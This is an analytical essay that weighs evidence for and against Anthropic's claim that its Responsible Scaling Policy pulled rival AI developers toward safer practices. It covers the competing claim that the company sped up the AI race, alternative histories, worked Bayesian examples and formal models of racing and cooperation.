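# How to Judge Whether Anthropic's "Race to the Top" Has Worked

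## The claim, the opposing claim, and what would count as a test

Anthropic trains and sells large AI models under the name Claude. Former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021, and its main competitors are OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its leaders believe that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. They justify building it partly by arguing that a careful developer, if it is among the firms with the most capable models, can pull its rivals toward safer practices. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". Critics say the company has mostly made everyone develop AI faster.

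Much of the argument depends on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy of if-then rules that the company published in September 2023. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, the company was supposed to have stricter safeguards in place. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). It described ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3 in some detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined. It first applied ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy as version 3.0 and removed the commitment to pause unilaterally.

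### Two claims about the same company

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has defended the strategy repeatedly, and *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports his most pointed defense, from October 2026. A month earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had described the strategy as a middle way between refusing to build AI, which would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and building it too fast, which would be reckless. So Anthropic set out to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, and "to make safety something on which AI companies compete".

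Amodei has also argued that if one company does well on safety without losing ground commercially, others have an incentive to do the same. The pressure, he says, comes from regulation, from people choosing where to work, and sometimes from customers. Rivals can respond to it without sharing Anthropic's worries. But Anthropic has to be a serious competitor, which Amodei has said sometimes means leading the industry. The plan therefore requires capable models, so it is hard to use them as evidence against it.

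Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI, the way they build it matters enormously. The case for Anthropic's strategy depends on this premise about other developers, so someone who thinks the field would have been noticeably smaller or slower without Anthropic has much less reason to accept the strategy.

A narrower version of the claim is tied to the RSP. In the post introducing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) recalled its original hope that announcing an RSP would encourage other AI companies to introduce similar policies, and that these would in time become industry standards or inform laws. This narrower claim is much easier to check than a general statement about safety becoming something companies compete on, because it has an act, a date and an expected response.

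Many people make the acceleration claim, and one of the clearest statements of it comes from a former employee, Shaya Zarkesh. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, later led an internal infrastructure team, and left around August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) wrote that the company had "significantly accelerated the AI race" by pushing the frontier itself, by speeding up Chinese developers through distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one), and by adding to the pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build better AI).

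Zarkesh argues that Anthropic's hawkish view of its competitors and of China has held back cooperation between companies and between countries, and considers this effect more worrying than the others. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by its distrust of whoever would lead otherwise, so its speed would be harder to defend if it viewed OpenAI more charitably. Zarkesh suspects that this gives the company an institutional reason to stay pessimistic about its rivals.

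Both claims can be true, though people often argue as if only one could be. Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with important precedents on safety and transparency. A company could raise its rivals' standards and push them to move faster in the same year, even with the same product launch. Refuting one claim would not establish the other, and confirming both would not show which effect was larger.

### Four links that can fail separately

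"Race to the top" sounds like a single proposition. For the strategy to have worked in the sense its defenders need, four things have to be true:

1. Rival developers adopted policies similar to Anthropic's.
2. Those policies changed what the rivals actually do.
3. Anthropic caused the change.
4. The gain in safety exceeds any harm from faster development.

Adoption is the easiest to check, because developers publish their safety frameworks and anyone can compare them. Readers can disagree about how similar the frameworks must be to count as adoption, but they can all examine the same texts.

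Counting the companies that have adopted frameworks can overstate or understate how much conduct has changed. Holden Karnofsky, who helped invent RSPs and led the work on version 3.0, gave his personal view in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that if a company makes a commitment just to look good, the commitment probably has little or no effect, and the company will probably abandon it once it would constrain the company. Conduct could also improve without any matching policy. For example, a rival might copy one of Anthropic's safeguards because it works and never write about it.

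The causal link is the hardest of the four to establish, because developers can act alike without copying one another. *Two Anthropics* (2026), an essay on the company's business and founding thesis, objects that similar frameworks at rival laboratories do not prove that Anthropic produced them, since shared regulatory pressure could explain the resemblance. A common cause could be a government request that every large developer write a safety policy, or a worrying capability that several developers reach within a few months of one another.

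Karnofsky's history of the RSP contains another candidate. He recounts that in 2023 he worked with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, to develop the basic idea of these policies and pitch it. So Anthropic was an early and prominent adopter of an idea that people outside the company were already promoting. Its adoption mattered a great deal if OpenAI or Google DeepMind would have ignored METR's pitch until a competitor adopted the idea, but less than the sequence of dates suggests if the pitch would have persuaded them by itself. The resemblance between the finished documents cannot show which is true.

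Some of the strategy's critics concede the causal point anyway. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long and mostly hostile analysis, lists among the arguments in the company's favor that it has "probably counterfactually improved" some of its competitors' safety practices, meaning compared with what would have happened without Anthropic. This concession is some evidence, because its author has no evident motive to flatter the company, but it is an outsider's judgment rather than a record of how any rival made its decisions.

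The remaining question is whether the gains outweigh the harms, and two people who agree on all the facts could still reach opposite answers. Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that people's opinion of the company depends on which parts they care about most and what they think would be sufficient. A developer can be the best of the available alternatives and still fall short of what the situation requires. Someone who believes that competent, well-meaning engineering will handle the dangers of AI can put a high value on better safeguards across the industry, while someone who believes the hard problems lie well beyond those safeguards will value them less and give more weight to every lost month.

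The acceleration claim has the same weakness. If a rival released a strong model soon after Anthropic did, that does not show that Anthropic caused the rival to hurry. OpenAI and Google were already competing with each other, and falling hardware costs or a widely known research advance would bring everyone's releases forward. Critics and defenders should both apply the same standard of proof to claims that Anthropic influenced rivals' safety frameworks and claims that it influenced their release dates.

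### Anthropic's own assessment

In the February 2026 announcement, Anthropic assessed its original theory of how the RSP would do good. Unusually for a company, it listed its policy's failures alongside the successes. But this was a self-assessment, published to explain why Anthropic was changing the policy, so the evidence for each item needs checking.

The first success Anthropic lists is its own safeguards. Its ASL-3 standard for released models is mainly aimed at people with modest resources and expertise who try to make chemical or biological weapons. To meet it, the company developed increasingly accurate classifiers, which are programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous content. Anthropic also says that implementing the whole standard proved feasible at a reasonable cost.

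Karnofsky, an insider, supports this. He believes Anthropic would not have reached its current resistance to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions) without something very much like the RSP, because the work needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities. He is unsure whether the result justified all the effort. He calls the record on information security mixed, because the RSP prompted useful work but the company may have focused too much on preventing theft of its models and too little on duller, broader improvements.

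A race to the top requires better safeguards at Anthropic, because without them rivals would have nothing to match. But those safeguards alone are not yet a race to the top, since they would look the same if no rival were paying attention.

The item that bears directly on the claim is Anthropic's statement that the RSP "did encourage other AI companies to adopt somewhat similar standards". As support, Anthropic writes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the announcement. It adds that some companies have introduced classifiers for biological weapons that resemble its own ASL-3 defenses. The timing alone does not show that the RSP caused the two rivals to adopt their frameworks, and the post does not discuss what else might have prompted them in those months.

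The last success is in law. Anthropic says that the principles behind voluntary policies, including its own, helped to inform early AI regulation, and it names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the European Union's AI Act. It says all of these start to require frontier developers to create and publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. The causal claim is weaker here, since Anthropic shares the credit with other voluntary standards. Karnofsky also sees a success, but a limited one. He writes that requiring developers to have a policy of this type makes up much of the content of the promising laws, but that regulation requiring specific and ambitious safeguards, or a pause under certain circumstances, has not come close to happening.

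There were also failures. Anthropic had hoped that its capability thresholds would create consensus. When a model crossed one, the company would apply the safeguards itself and take the evidence to other developers and governments, hoping they would act too. But it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution, but it admits that its uncertainty gave it only a weak public case for asking others to act.

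Karnofsky judges the policy more favorably on this item than Anthropic, his employer, does. He thinks RSPs have had some success in building common knowledge about risk, because as models improved on dangerous-capability tests, companies acknowledged greater risk and spent more on safeguards when they could have written harder tests instead. The accounts differ mainly because Anthropic's post compares progress with a point at which the industry and governments would act together, while Karnofsky compares it with no movement at all.

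The other failure Anthropic admits concerns government. It says that governments have acted slowly on AI safety, that policy has shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth, and that discussion of safety has yet to gain real traction at the US federal level. This matters because the original plan relied on governments for its later stages. Anthropic expected that one company would find some of the safeguards for very capable models difficult or impossible to provide, and hoped that by then the world would see the danger and help. It now cites the research organization RAND, which judged the highest level of security for model weights, the files that make up a trained model, to be "currently not possible".

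The assessment covers the four links unevenly. It has a good deal on adoption, some material on conduct, and an assertion about cause, but nothing on whether Anthropic's own progress sped anyone up.

### Criteria from outside the company

Others have proposed their own criteria, some at Anthropic's invitation. Evan Hubinger leads the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job includes finding places where Anthropic may be making a mistake about safety. In his thread on the forum LessWrong, *evhub's Shortform*, he asked what the company should do differently. One commenter replied that an ideal Anthropic would make substantial progress on technical safety, use its voice to make people take AI risk more seriously, support safety regulation, and not substantially accelerate the arms race. The commenter judged that the real Anthropic had made a little progress on technical safety, led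 people to take the risk less seriously, obstructed regulation, and substantially accelerated the race.

The scorecard is useful because it counts acceleration alongside the benefits, which Anthropic's own assessment does not. The critic also proposes a way to weigh them, which is that Anthropic should earn each push of the frontier through substantial progress on the other three counts. But the scorecard doesn't measure whether rivals became safer. A reader who agreed with all four marks would learn only that the benefits of a race to the top would have to outweigh a large downside. Words like "substantially" are also left undefined, so a defender could use the same scorecard to give Anthropic a pass on all four counts.

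A reply to the scorecard questions whether Anthropic has to accelerate the race in order to do its safety research. Its author puts the chance of this at less than 50%, and suggests that the company could stay a little behind its competitors and still survive, since a model that is 25% worse might not be much less profitable. This conflicts with Amodei's mechanism, in which a company influences its rivals only if it competes successfully.

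Other commenters asked for steps that anyone could verify. They wanted Anthropic to clarify publicly what it had promised in its early years about not advancing the state of the art, to appoint genuinely independent members to the trust that oversees it, and to call the present path to very powerful AI an unacceptable risk. These steps would test the company's character by showing whether it keeps its word, which is relevant to how far to believe its reports, but Anthropic could take all of them without influencing any rival. One commenter did make a prediction about rivals. This commenter wanted governments to run secure reading rooms where outside evaluators could examine new models early, and expected that the other major developers would not be hard to bring in if Anthropic pushed for the plan.

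Nate Soares, a longtime critic of the companies building advanced AI, sets a higher bar. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted as So8res (2026), he argued that anyone who sets out to build superintelligence because they can do it more safely than the competition also takes on a greater responsibility, to do everything in their power to change the circumstances that make building it seem necessary. By that standard, all four links could hold and Anthropic would still fall short if it had settled for being the best competitor in a race it could have done more to stop.

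Mikhail Samin, who has written a long indictment of Anthropic's leadership, asked its employees whether they could say in advance what kind of evidence would cause them to leave. People can get used to disappointments that come one at a time, and a written standard is harder to change unnoticed. At least one employee has published a partial list of what would make them leave, including a severe or willful violation of the RSP and misleading the public about it. That is a real commitment, but it concerns Anthropic's conduct and would not be triggered by the discovery that rivals had ignored Anthropic all along.

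Anthropic does not appear to have said publicly what would count as failure for the strategy as a whole. The February 2026 assessment lists disappointments after the event but no result that would have led the company to conclude that the race to the top had failed. Two statements from 2023 come close. Anthropic said that it must make every effort to avoid a situation in which safety-motivated research speeds up the deployment of dangerous technology, and that if AI turned out to be very hard to make safe, its role would be to sound the alarm. The first sets an aim but gives no way to measure it. The second depends on how hard the technical problem is, not on how rivals behave, and Samin reported that he had seen no account of how the company would know when to sound the alarm.

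In the 2023 introduction that Karnofsky quotes, METR described a way for RSPs to backfire. Cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead, and the policies would then increase the risk. METR proposed an escape clause that would let a cautious developer keep going if it had exhausted its other options and said openly that its work was no longer safe. This warning was about responsible companies going too slowly, so it has no bearing on the acceleration claim, which is that one of them went too fast.

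Anthropic's people have offered two expectations about the future that can partly serve as a failure condition. Karnofsky hopes that other companies will adopt policies like version 3.0, with its published Risk Reports (regular accounts of how dangerous a company's models are and what it is doing about it). If they commit to producing such reports and Anthropic does its own well, he expects pressure on the others to make theirs good. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, as part of a plan that he said would encourage a race to the top. People can watch from the start whether rivals follow, rather than having to reconstruct it years later. But Amodei also called on governments to require the same of every frontier company, which would make the result harder to interpret. Rivals would then be complying with a law, and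 Anthropic's share of the credit would depend on how much its example and lobbying contributed to that law.

### How much one piece of evidence can show

Nobody can rerun the years since 2021 without Anthropic, and there are too few frontier developers for statistics to help much. With a single case, we should ask how probable each piece of evidence would be if the claim were true, and how probable if it were false. Only the ratio of these two probabilities matters. Samin asked Anthropic's employees to make this comparison. After listing conduct he found troubling, he asked how likely they would be to see all of it if the leadership cared mostly about winning, and how likely if the company was as trustworthy as it says.

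Political scientists use the term "hoop test" for a minimum requirement that a claim must meet. If the RSP caused a rival's framework, the rival must have known about the RSP before it settled on the framework. A draft that the rival finished before learning of the RSP would disprove the claim for that company. Passing the test proves very little, because Anthropic did not cause most of what happened after September 2023. The acceleration claim must pass a similar test. If a rival had fixed its launch date before Anthropic's latest release and did not move it, that release cannot have brought the launch forward.

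A "smoking gun" works the other way. If a rival's internal memo told staff to write a safety framework because Anthropic had one and customers were asking, that would be very hard to explain unless Anthropic had some influence. For the acceleration claim, the equivalent would be a message bringing a launch forward by a month to get ahead of Claude. Failing to find such documents is only weak evidence against either claim, because companies rarely write these things down so plainly and even more rarely let outsiders read them.

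Some evidence fits both claims about equally well, and Anthropic's commercial success is the best example. The race to the top depends on it, since rivals have little reason to imitate a company that is losing. The acceleration claim predicts it too, because a weak competitor puts nobody under pressure. People on both sides cite the company's strong models as support, but they are almost no help in deciding between the two claims.

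An example with invented numbers shows how much the strengths can differ. We start from even odds that Anthropic caused a particular rival to adopt a safety framework, so Anthropic was the cause in fifty of a hundred possible histories. In this example, the rival published a similar framework a few months after the RSP. We give that a probability of 0.9 if Anthropic was the cause and 0.6 if it was not, since other pressures might well have had the same result. The framework then appears in 45 of the fifty histories where Anthropic was the cause and 30 of the fifty where it was not, so the probability that Anthropic was the cause is 45 out of 75, or 60%.

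We assume the memo has a 0.2 probability of appearing if Anthropic was the cause and a 0.01 probability if it was not. On average, it then appears in ten of the fifty histories where Anthropic was the cause and 0.5 of the fifty where it was not. If the memo appears, the probability that Anthropic was the cause is therefore 10/10.5, or about 95%.

| Evidence (illustrative) | Probability if Anthropic was the cause | Probability if it was not | Claim, from 50%, if found | Claim, from 50%, if not found |
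|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar framework soon after the RSP | 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% | 20% |
| Rival's memo crediting Anthropic | 0.2 | 0.01 | about 95% | about 45% |

The last column shows why the two kinds of evidence feel so different in an argument. If no similar framework had appeared, the probability of the claim would have dropped to 20%, so the claim more or less needed one to appear. A missing memo lowers the probability by only about five points.

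Most of the disagreement is about the 0.6. Someone confident that governments would have obtained such frameworks from every large developer anyway might say 0.85, and then the rival's framework raises the claim's probability from 50% to only 51%. Someone who thinks hardly any company would have bothered without Anthropic's example might say 0.2, and the same document raises it to 82%. Both have read the framework correctly, so rereading it won't resolve their disagreement about what would have happened without Anthropic's RSP.

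Weak findings can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Five independent findings, each as strong as the framework in the example, would raise the probability of the claim from 50% to about 88%. But if OpenAI and Google DeepMind both wrote their frameworks because the same officials asked them to, the second framework adds almost nothing to the evidence from the first. Similar headings in the two documents add almost nothing either, because a common cause can produce any number of similarities.

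Copying Anthropic and responding to a common cause should produce different behavior. Companies answering the same request will tend to act near its deadline and to cover what it asked for. A company copying Anthropic is more likely to reproduce odd features that no official requested, and to adopt an expensive safeguard only after Anthropic has shown that customers will put up with it. If rivals take their cue from Anthropic, they should also be more inclined to loosen their own policies after it loosens one of its own. In the question-and-answer part of his post, Karnofsky himself asked whether version 3.0, which no longer has the pause commitment, sends a "race-to-the-bottom" signal. A defender of the race to the top who is sure that nobody would copy Anthropic's retreats needs some reason to think that rivals copied its stricter policies.

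## Compared with what: the alternative histories and what models of racing predict

Anyone who says that a rival copied Anthropic, or hurried because of it, is assuming that the rival would otherwise have acted differently. People who argue about the company have at least four alternative histories in mind, and they rarely say which. In the first, nobody founds Anthropic. In the second, Anthropic exists but keeps its models behind the best ones. In the third, it builds everything it actually built but never publishes an RSP. In the fourth, it publishes the RSP and keeps its promise to stop, alone if necessary, when its own rules require it. Anthropic can look good compared with one of these histories and bad compared with another.

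### Four alternative histories

The widest comparison is with a world in which nobody founded Anthropic, so it includes every benefit and harm of the company's existence. Defenders like it because OpenAI and Google DeepMind would still be racing in that world, and they doubt that those two companies would have been more careful without Anthropic. The broadest form of the acceleration claim needs the same comparison. But this alternative history is incomplete unless it includes where the founders went instead.

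*My understanding of Anthropic strategy*, written in early 2023 by someone deciding whether to work there, describes the founders as people who had led safety and policy work at OpenAI. Commenters objected that Dario Amodei's LinkedIn page also credited him with leading the effort to build GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that came before ChatGPT. Without Anthropic, then, OpenAI might have moved faster or the field might have moved more slowly, depending on what the founders did instead. If they had stayed, OpenAI would have kept some of its strongest builders and advocates of caution. If they had gone to universities or charities, the companies building the most advanced models would have lost both.

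Critics who think Anthropic does useful safety work often prefer a world in which it does that work with models slightly behind the frontier. The commenter in Evan Hubinger's thread who thought the company could survive with a model 25% worse was making this comparison. It is probably the most damaging comparison for Anthropic, because a company doesn't need the best model to publish a policy or lobby for a law. Anthropic could therefore provide many of the same benefits while avoiding much of the acceleration.

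Anthropic's staff had answers to this. According to *My understanding of Anthropic strategy*, a 2023 account, they thought that aligning very advanced AI (getting it to do what people intend) could not be solved separately from building it. Its writer added in the comments that Anthropic needed investors and revenue because keeping up with the best models costs more than it expected donors to provide, and that it wanted a major developer's standing in policy debates. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously*, an outsider's summary of the strategy, calls this standing "a seat at the table". These reasons support being near the frontier more strongly than being at the very front of it, and one reader of the 2023 account asked why the company needed to mention competing with DeepMind or OpenAI at all.

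When Anthropic credits its RSP with encouraging other companies, it is making a much narrower comparison, with a world where it built the same models but published no policy. Acceleration hardly matters here, because the releases are the same in both histories. This is the easiest comparison for Anthropic to win, since the RSP only has to have done more good than harm, but it is also the least useful for judging whether the company should exist.

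A commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that conditional policies diverted people who worry about AI from campaigning for measures that would slow it directly, such as liability for harms or a moratorium on new data centers. The commenter guessed that around 60% of the community's talent and funding had moved to work on conditional policies. Holden Karnofsky disagreed. He had seen hardly any political appetite for slowing AI down, and he thought that testing models for dangerous capabilities had always attracted more resources than conditional policies and was useful without them. If the commenter is right, a world without an RSP would have had weaker company policies but perhaps a stronger campaign for binding law, though nobody can observe how strong that campaign would have been.

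In the last alternative history, which splits from ours only in February 2026, Anthropic keeps its commitment to pause even if no other company does. Critics of version 3.0 rely on this history. Karnofsky wrote at the time that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability of models crossing the next major thresholds within two years. People understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once that happened. He saw no plausible way to achieve this so soon without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He expected a lone pause to make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and to help its rivals raise money and recruit. Supporters of a lone pause expect that governments would find it hard to dismiss a warning that involved such a sacrifice.

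A company that kept such a commitment might also never trigger it, and so never pause. Karnofsky described enormous pressure to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities, because declaring the opposite could do the company great damage. He did not think the company had made unreasonable calls, but he wanted the pressure gone. A commenter drew the opposite lesson, that people should doubt a company's ability to govern itself if the prospect of a pause distorts its judgment of risk.

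If the race to the top and the acceleration claim were both true, the four histories would differ from the actual one roughly like this:

| Alternative history | Rivals' policies | Rivals' safeguards | Pace | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Anthropic | Fewer or later, unless outside pressure was enough | No Anthropic defenses to copy | Slower, or a faster OpenAI if it kept the people and money | No Anthropic example or lobbying |
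| Behind the frontier | Similar texts, under less competitive pressure | Less proof that a leading product can carry them | Fewer rival launches brought forward | A weaker voice for Anthropic |
| At the frontier, no RSP | Later or different in form | Weaker defenses at Anthropic, so less to match | About the same | Fewer tested practices for lawmakers to adopt |
| At the frontier, keeps the pause commitment | Firmer, if rivals believe the commitment | More urgent work before each threshold | Anthropic stops; rivals slow down or take its customers | Either alarm or a loss of credibility |

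### Who else would have done it

All four comparisons depend on replaceability, or how much of what Anthropic did others would have done anyway. Suppose we could measure Anthropic's apparent safety benefit, B, and apparent acceleration harm, A, on the same scale. If others would have produced a share q of the benefit and caused a share r of the harm without Anthropic, its net effect is (1 − q)B − (1 − r)A.

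If B and A are both 10, someone who thinks others would have supplied half the benefit and 90% of the harm calculates a net gain of 5 − 1 = 4. Someone who swaps the two shares calculates a net loss of 4. Defenders tend to assume that the harm would have happened without Anthropic, and critics tend to assume the same about the benefit. Either may be right, but anyone who says "someone else would have done it" about only one of them should explain why it doesn't apply to the other.

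The origin of the RSP is the best evidence that some of the benefit was replaceable. Karnofsky and METR developed the idea in 2023 to test practices that regulators could later require, to build more agreement about the risks, and to put pressure on companies to get protections ready in time. None of these aims depended on Anthropic. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, but he was not yet working for the company, which he joined full-time in January 2025. METR also had links to OpenAI, where its founder, Beth Barnes, had done alignment research, so the idea could have reached the industry by more than one route.

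Even without Anthropic's example, a large developer would also have had reason to write some kind of safety policy because of the timing. Karnofsky recalls that RSPs appeared when the prospects for aggressive regulation were near their peak. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most eminent AI researchers, had publicly warned of catastrophic risks a few months earlier, and a British summit on AI safety and a US executive order were about to follow.

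In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025 with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky recalled that animal welfare campaigners funded by his former foundation, Open Philanthropy, got grocers and fast-food chains to promise to use only cage-free eggs. A handful of protesters could be enough, and the promises spread quickly once a few companies had made them. He put adherence at around 50%, maybe more. He used the example to argue that companies will accept cheap improvements long before governments require them. But in his account the pressure came from campaigners, and no egg buyer led the market by example. If AI works the same way, METR and some bad publicity might have persuaded AI companies to adopt safety frameworks without a safety-minded competitor.

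A non-profit cannot show that a company can follow such a policy and still win customers. It would therefore help to know what other developers told METR when they met in 2023, especially before Anthropic announced its RSP. Expensive safeguards also look harder to replace than documents. Karnofsky's account of the jailbreak classifiers suggests that even Anthropic needed the pressure of its RSP to build them. A rival could have written a framework in response to a phone call from a minister, but it would have needed a stronger reason to build the classifiers. So q may be high for policies and much lower for safeguards.

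As for the harm, *My understanding of Anthropic strategy* reports an argument that OpenAI already meant to advance as fast as it could, so another competitor gave it no more reason to hurry. Anthropic might even have slowed OpenAI by drawing away investors and customers. It would have had this effect if the money available for AI was more or less fixed. But the account also raises the possibility that the money grew, because a successful new company shows how valuable the best models are and makes investors keener on the whole industry. In that case, some of Anthropic's funding would not otherwise have gone into AI, and OpenAI's funding grew as well.

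Staff are harder to replace than money. When Rob Wiblin, who hosted the 80,000 Hours interview, asked what would happen if Anthropic dropped out, Karnofsky said that AI progress would slow, mostly because its staff would no longer be working on capabilities. He then imagined that everyone in the world who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies, and expected only a slight slowdown, because others would take up the investment and much of the talent. So even a committed defender doesn't put r at 100%. Karnofsky would like AI to go slower, other things being equal, but thinks this slowdown would be bad on balance because safety work would be lost too.

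In the 2023 account, the strategy makes sense only if Anthropic brings forward a solution to the alignment problem by more time than it brings forward dangerous systems. If the company speeds up the arrival of very powerful AI by six months, its research and influence have to speed up the means of making it safe by more than six months. The condition is clear, but nobody can yet measure either speedup.

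### A race in which safety costs speed

Formal models cannot say which history would have happened. They can show which assumptions lead to which answer. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, gave the classic case for expecting competition to reduce safety. Their model is a race to build the first very powerful AI, and it works as follows:

1. There are n teams. Each has a capability c, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ, with all values equally likely.
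2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first and wins.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.
5. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

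In the simplest version no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all the teams have chosen the same safety level s, and one considers lowering its own by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it expects to gain εse/µ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases the change makes a disaster more likely by ε, for an expected loss of ε/n. The team no longer has a reason to lower its safety level when the gain and the loss are equal, at s = µ/(en). The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least as large as en.

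If µ = 1 and e = 1, a developer gains as much by dropping all precautions as it would by going from the lowest possible capability to the highest, and every developer considers losing the race as bad as a catastrophe. With two developers, each chooses a safety level of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With three, each chooses 1/3, and the chance is 67%. If the first two are OpenAI and Google DeepMind and the third is Anthropic, the founding of Anthropic made the world more dangerous, even though no developer in the model is less careful by nature than the others.

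By the same formula, a newcomer could make up for its arrival by reducing enmity or by making complete precautions slow a team down less. If complete precautions lower a team's score by k units instead of one, the chosen safety level becomes µ/(ken).

| Developers | Enmity (e) | Speed cost of full safety (k) | Safety chosen | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 67% |
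| 3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 50% |
| 3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 25% |

Nobody has measured µ or e for real companies, so the percentages are not forecasts, but they do show what a third developer would have to change to break even. It could reduce the burden of safety by a third for every developer, or make the developers a third less hostile to one another's success. Karnofsky hopes Anthropic can do something close to the first through practical measures that others adopt. On the second, the former employee Shaya Zarkesh believes that Anthropic's distrust of its rivals has increased hostility.

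Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the race is more dangerous when every team knows every other team's capability, because the leader then chooses its safety level according to its lead. At e = 1, a lead of 0.6 allows a safety level of 0.6, and a lead of 0.1 allows only 0.1. With µ = 1, the chance of disaster rises to 67% for two developers and 75% for three. This matters for two of the alternative histories, because the leader can be more careful if a company stays well behind than if it competes closely. A safety policy that leads companies to publish how capable their models are could also make everyone more aware of how close the race is.

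A supporter of the race to the top rejects several of the model's assumptions. In the model, precautions make a disaster less likely if a team wins, but they can only hurt its chances of winning. Real precautions can also help a company compete, for example by making its product more reliable. The model's teams respond to one another only by racing. No team learns a cheaper way to take precautions from a competitor, or copies a competitor's precautions to protect its reputation. The model has no customers, employees or regulators to reward the safer team. Only the first AI counts, so a company cannot lose business over a bad release and do better next time.

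The model doesn't cover the acceleration claim either. It can show how adding a team changes the winner's level of safety, but not whether it makes the race end sooner. Anyone who cites the model against Anthropic is therefore making an argument about corner-cutting, and needs separate evidence about speed.

### When caution pays

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked what would lead competing AI companies to invest properly in safety. All three were at OpenAI at the time, and Amanda Askell has since joined Anthropic. They use "cooperate" to mean maintaining an acceptable level of investment in responsible development. Companies that cooperate in this sense can still compete fiercely on everything else, so such cooperation is closer to Anthropic's ambition than a plan to stop racing.

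Their analysis starts from four payoffs to a company: a if both it and its rival are careful, b if it is careful alone, c if it is careless while its rival is careful, and d if both are careless. If p is the company's estimate of the chance that its rival will be careful, being careful is the better choice when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

So a company is more likely to be cautious if it trusts its rival more (a higher p), gains more when both are careful (a higher a), loses less from being careful alone (a higher b), gains less from exploiting a careful rival (a lower c), or loses more when both are careless (a lower d).

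Suppose, using invented numbers, that a = 3, b = 0, c = 4 and d = 1. A company then expects 3p if it is careful and 3p + 1 if it is careless, so it does better by being careless however much it trusts its rival. Yet both companies would do better if both were careful than if both were careless, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. With these payoffs, an RSP that only convinced a rival of Anthropic's good intentions would give that rival no reason to be careful.

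If customers or courts punish a company that is careless while its competitor is careful, c falls to 2, and being careful becomes the better choice when p is above 50%. A credible public policy could then make a large difference by raising a rival's confidence that the company will be careful from 40% to 60%. If buyers also pay the careful company a premium of 1 whatever its rival does, a rises to 4 and b to 1, and any trust at all is enough, mostly because of the premium. So a published promise matters most in the middle case, where a company does better by being careful only if its rival is careful too.

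Askell and colleagues give reasons to doubt that AI companies have reached that point. Buyers can hardly judge how safe a complicated model is, and much of the harm from a failure would fall on people who never bought it. The researchers also expect cooperation to be harder when the leading companies are close together, because each has more to gain from speeding up slightly. A developer that catches up with the leaders therefore makes them harder to persuade, even if catching up is why they listen to it.

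Other industries show that competition doesn't always destroy safety. Drug companies also benefit from getting to market early, but Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason these companies don't race to the bottom is that regulation, liability and customers make safety failures expensive. Industry promises alone have a mixed record. The American nuclear industry's inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear program and impose real penalties. If so, a voluntary AI framework can do the most good by helping to bring about a law.

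They acknowledge one large assumption, that being early brings at least a moderate advantage. Latecomers sometimes do better because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. And if the AI contest has no finishing line, companies deal with each other repeatedly, so each can build trust and punish a rival that breaks it. Both possibilities would make a race to the bottom less likely than it is in *Racing to the Precipice*.

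### Whether anyone would agree to stop

Karnofsky rejects these models' shared assumption that most developers would rather be careful but fear being careful alone. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said that too many developers don't believe in the risks, or accept the risks for the chance of an enormous success. He said these developers would be delighted if Anthropic slowed down, because they would have a better chance of winning and of hiring people who want to work at the frontier. He therefore doesn't see Anthropic's situation as a prisoner's dilemma, and compared it to fighting off tigers in the wilderness.

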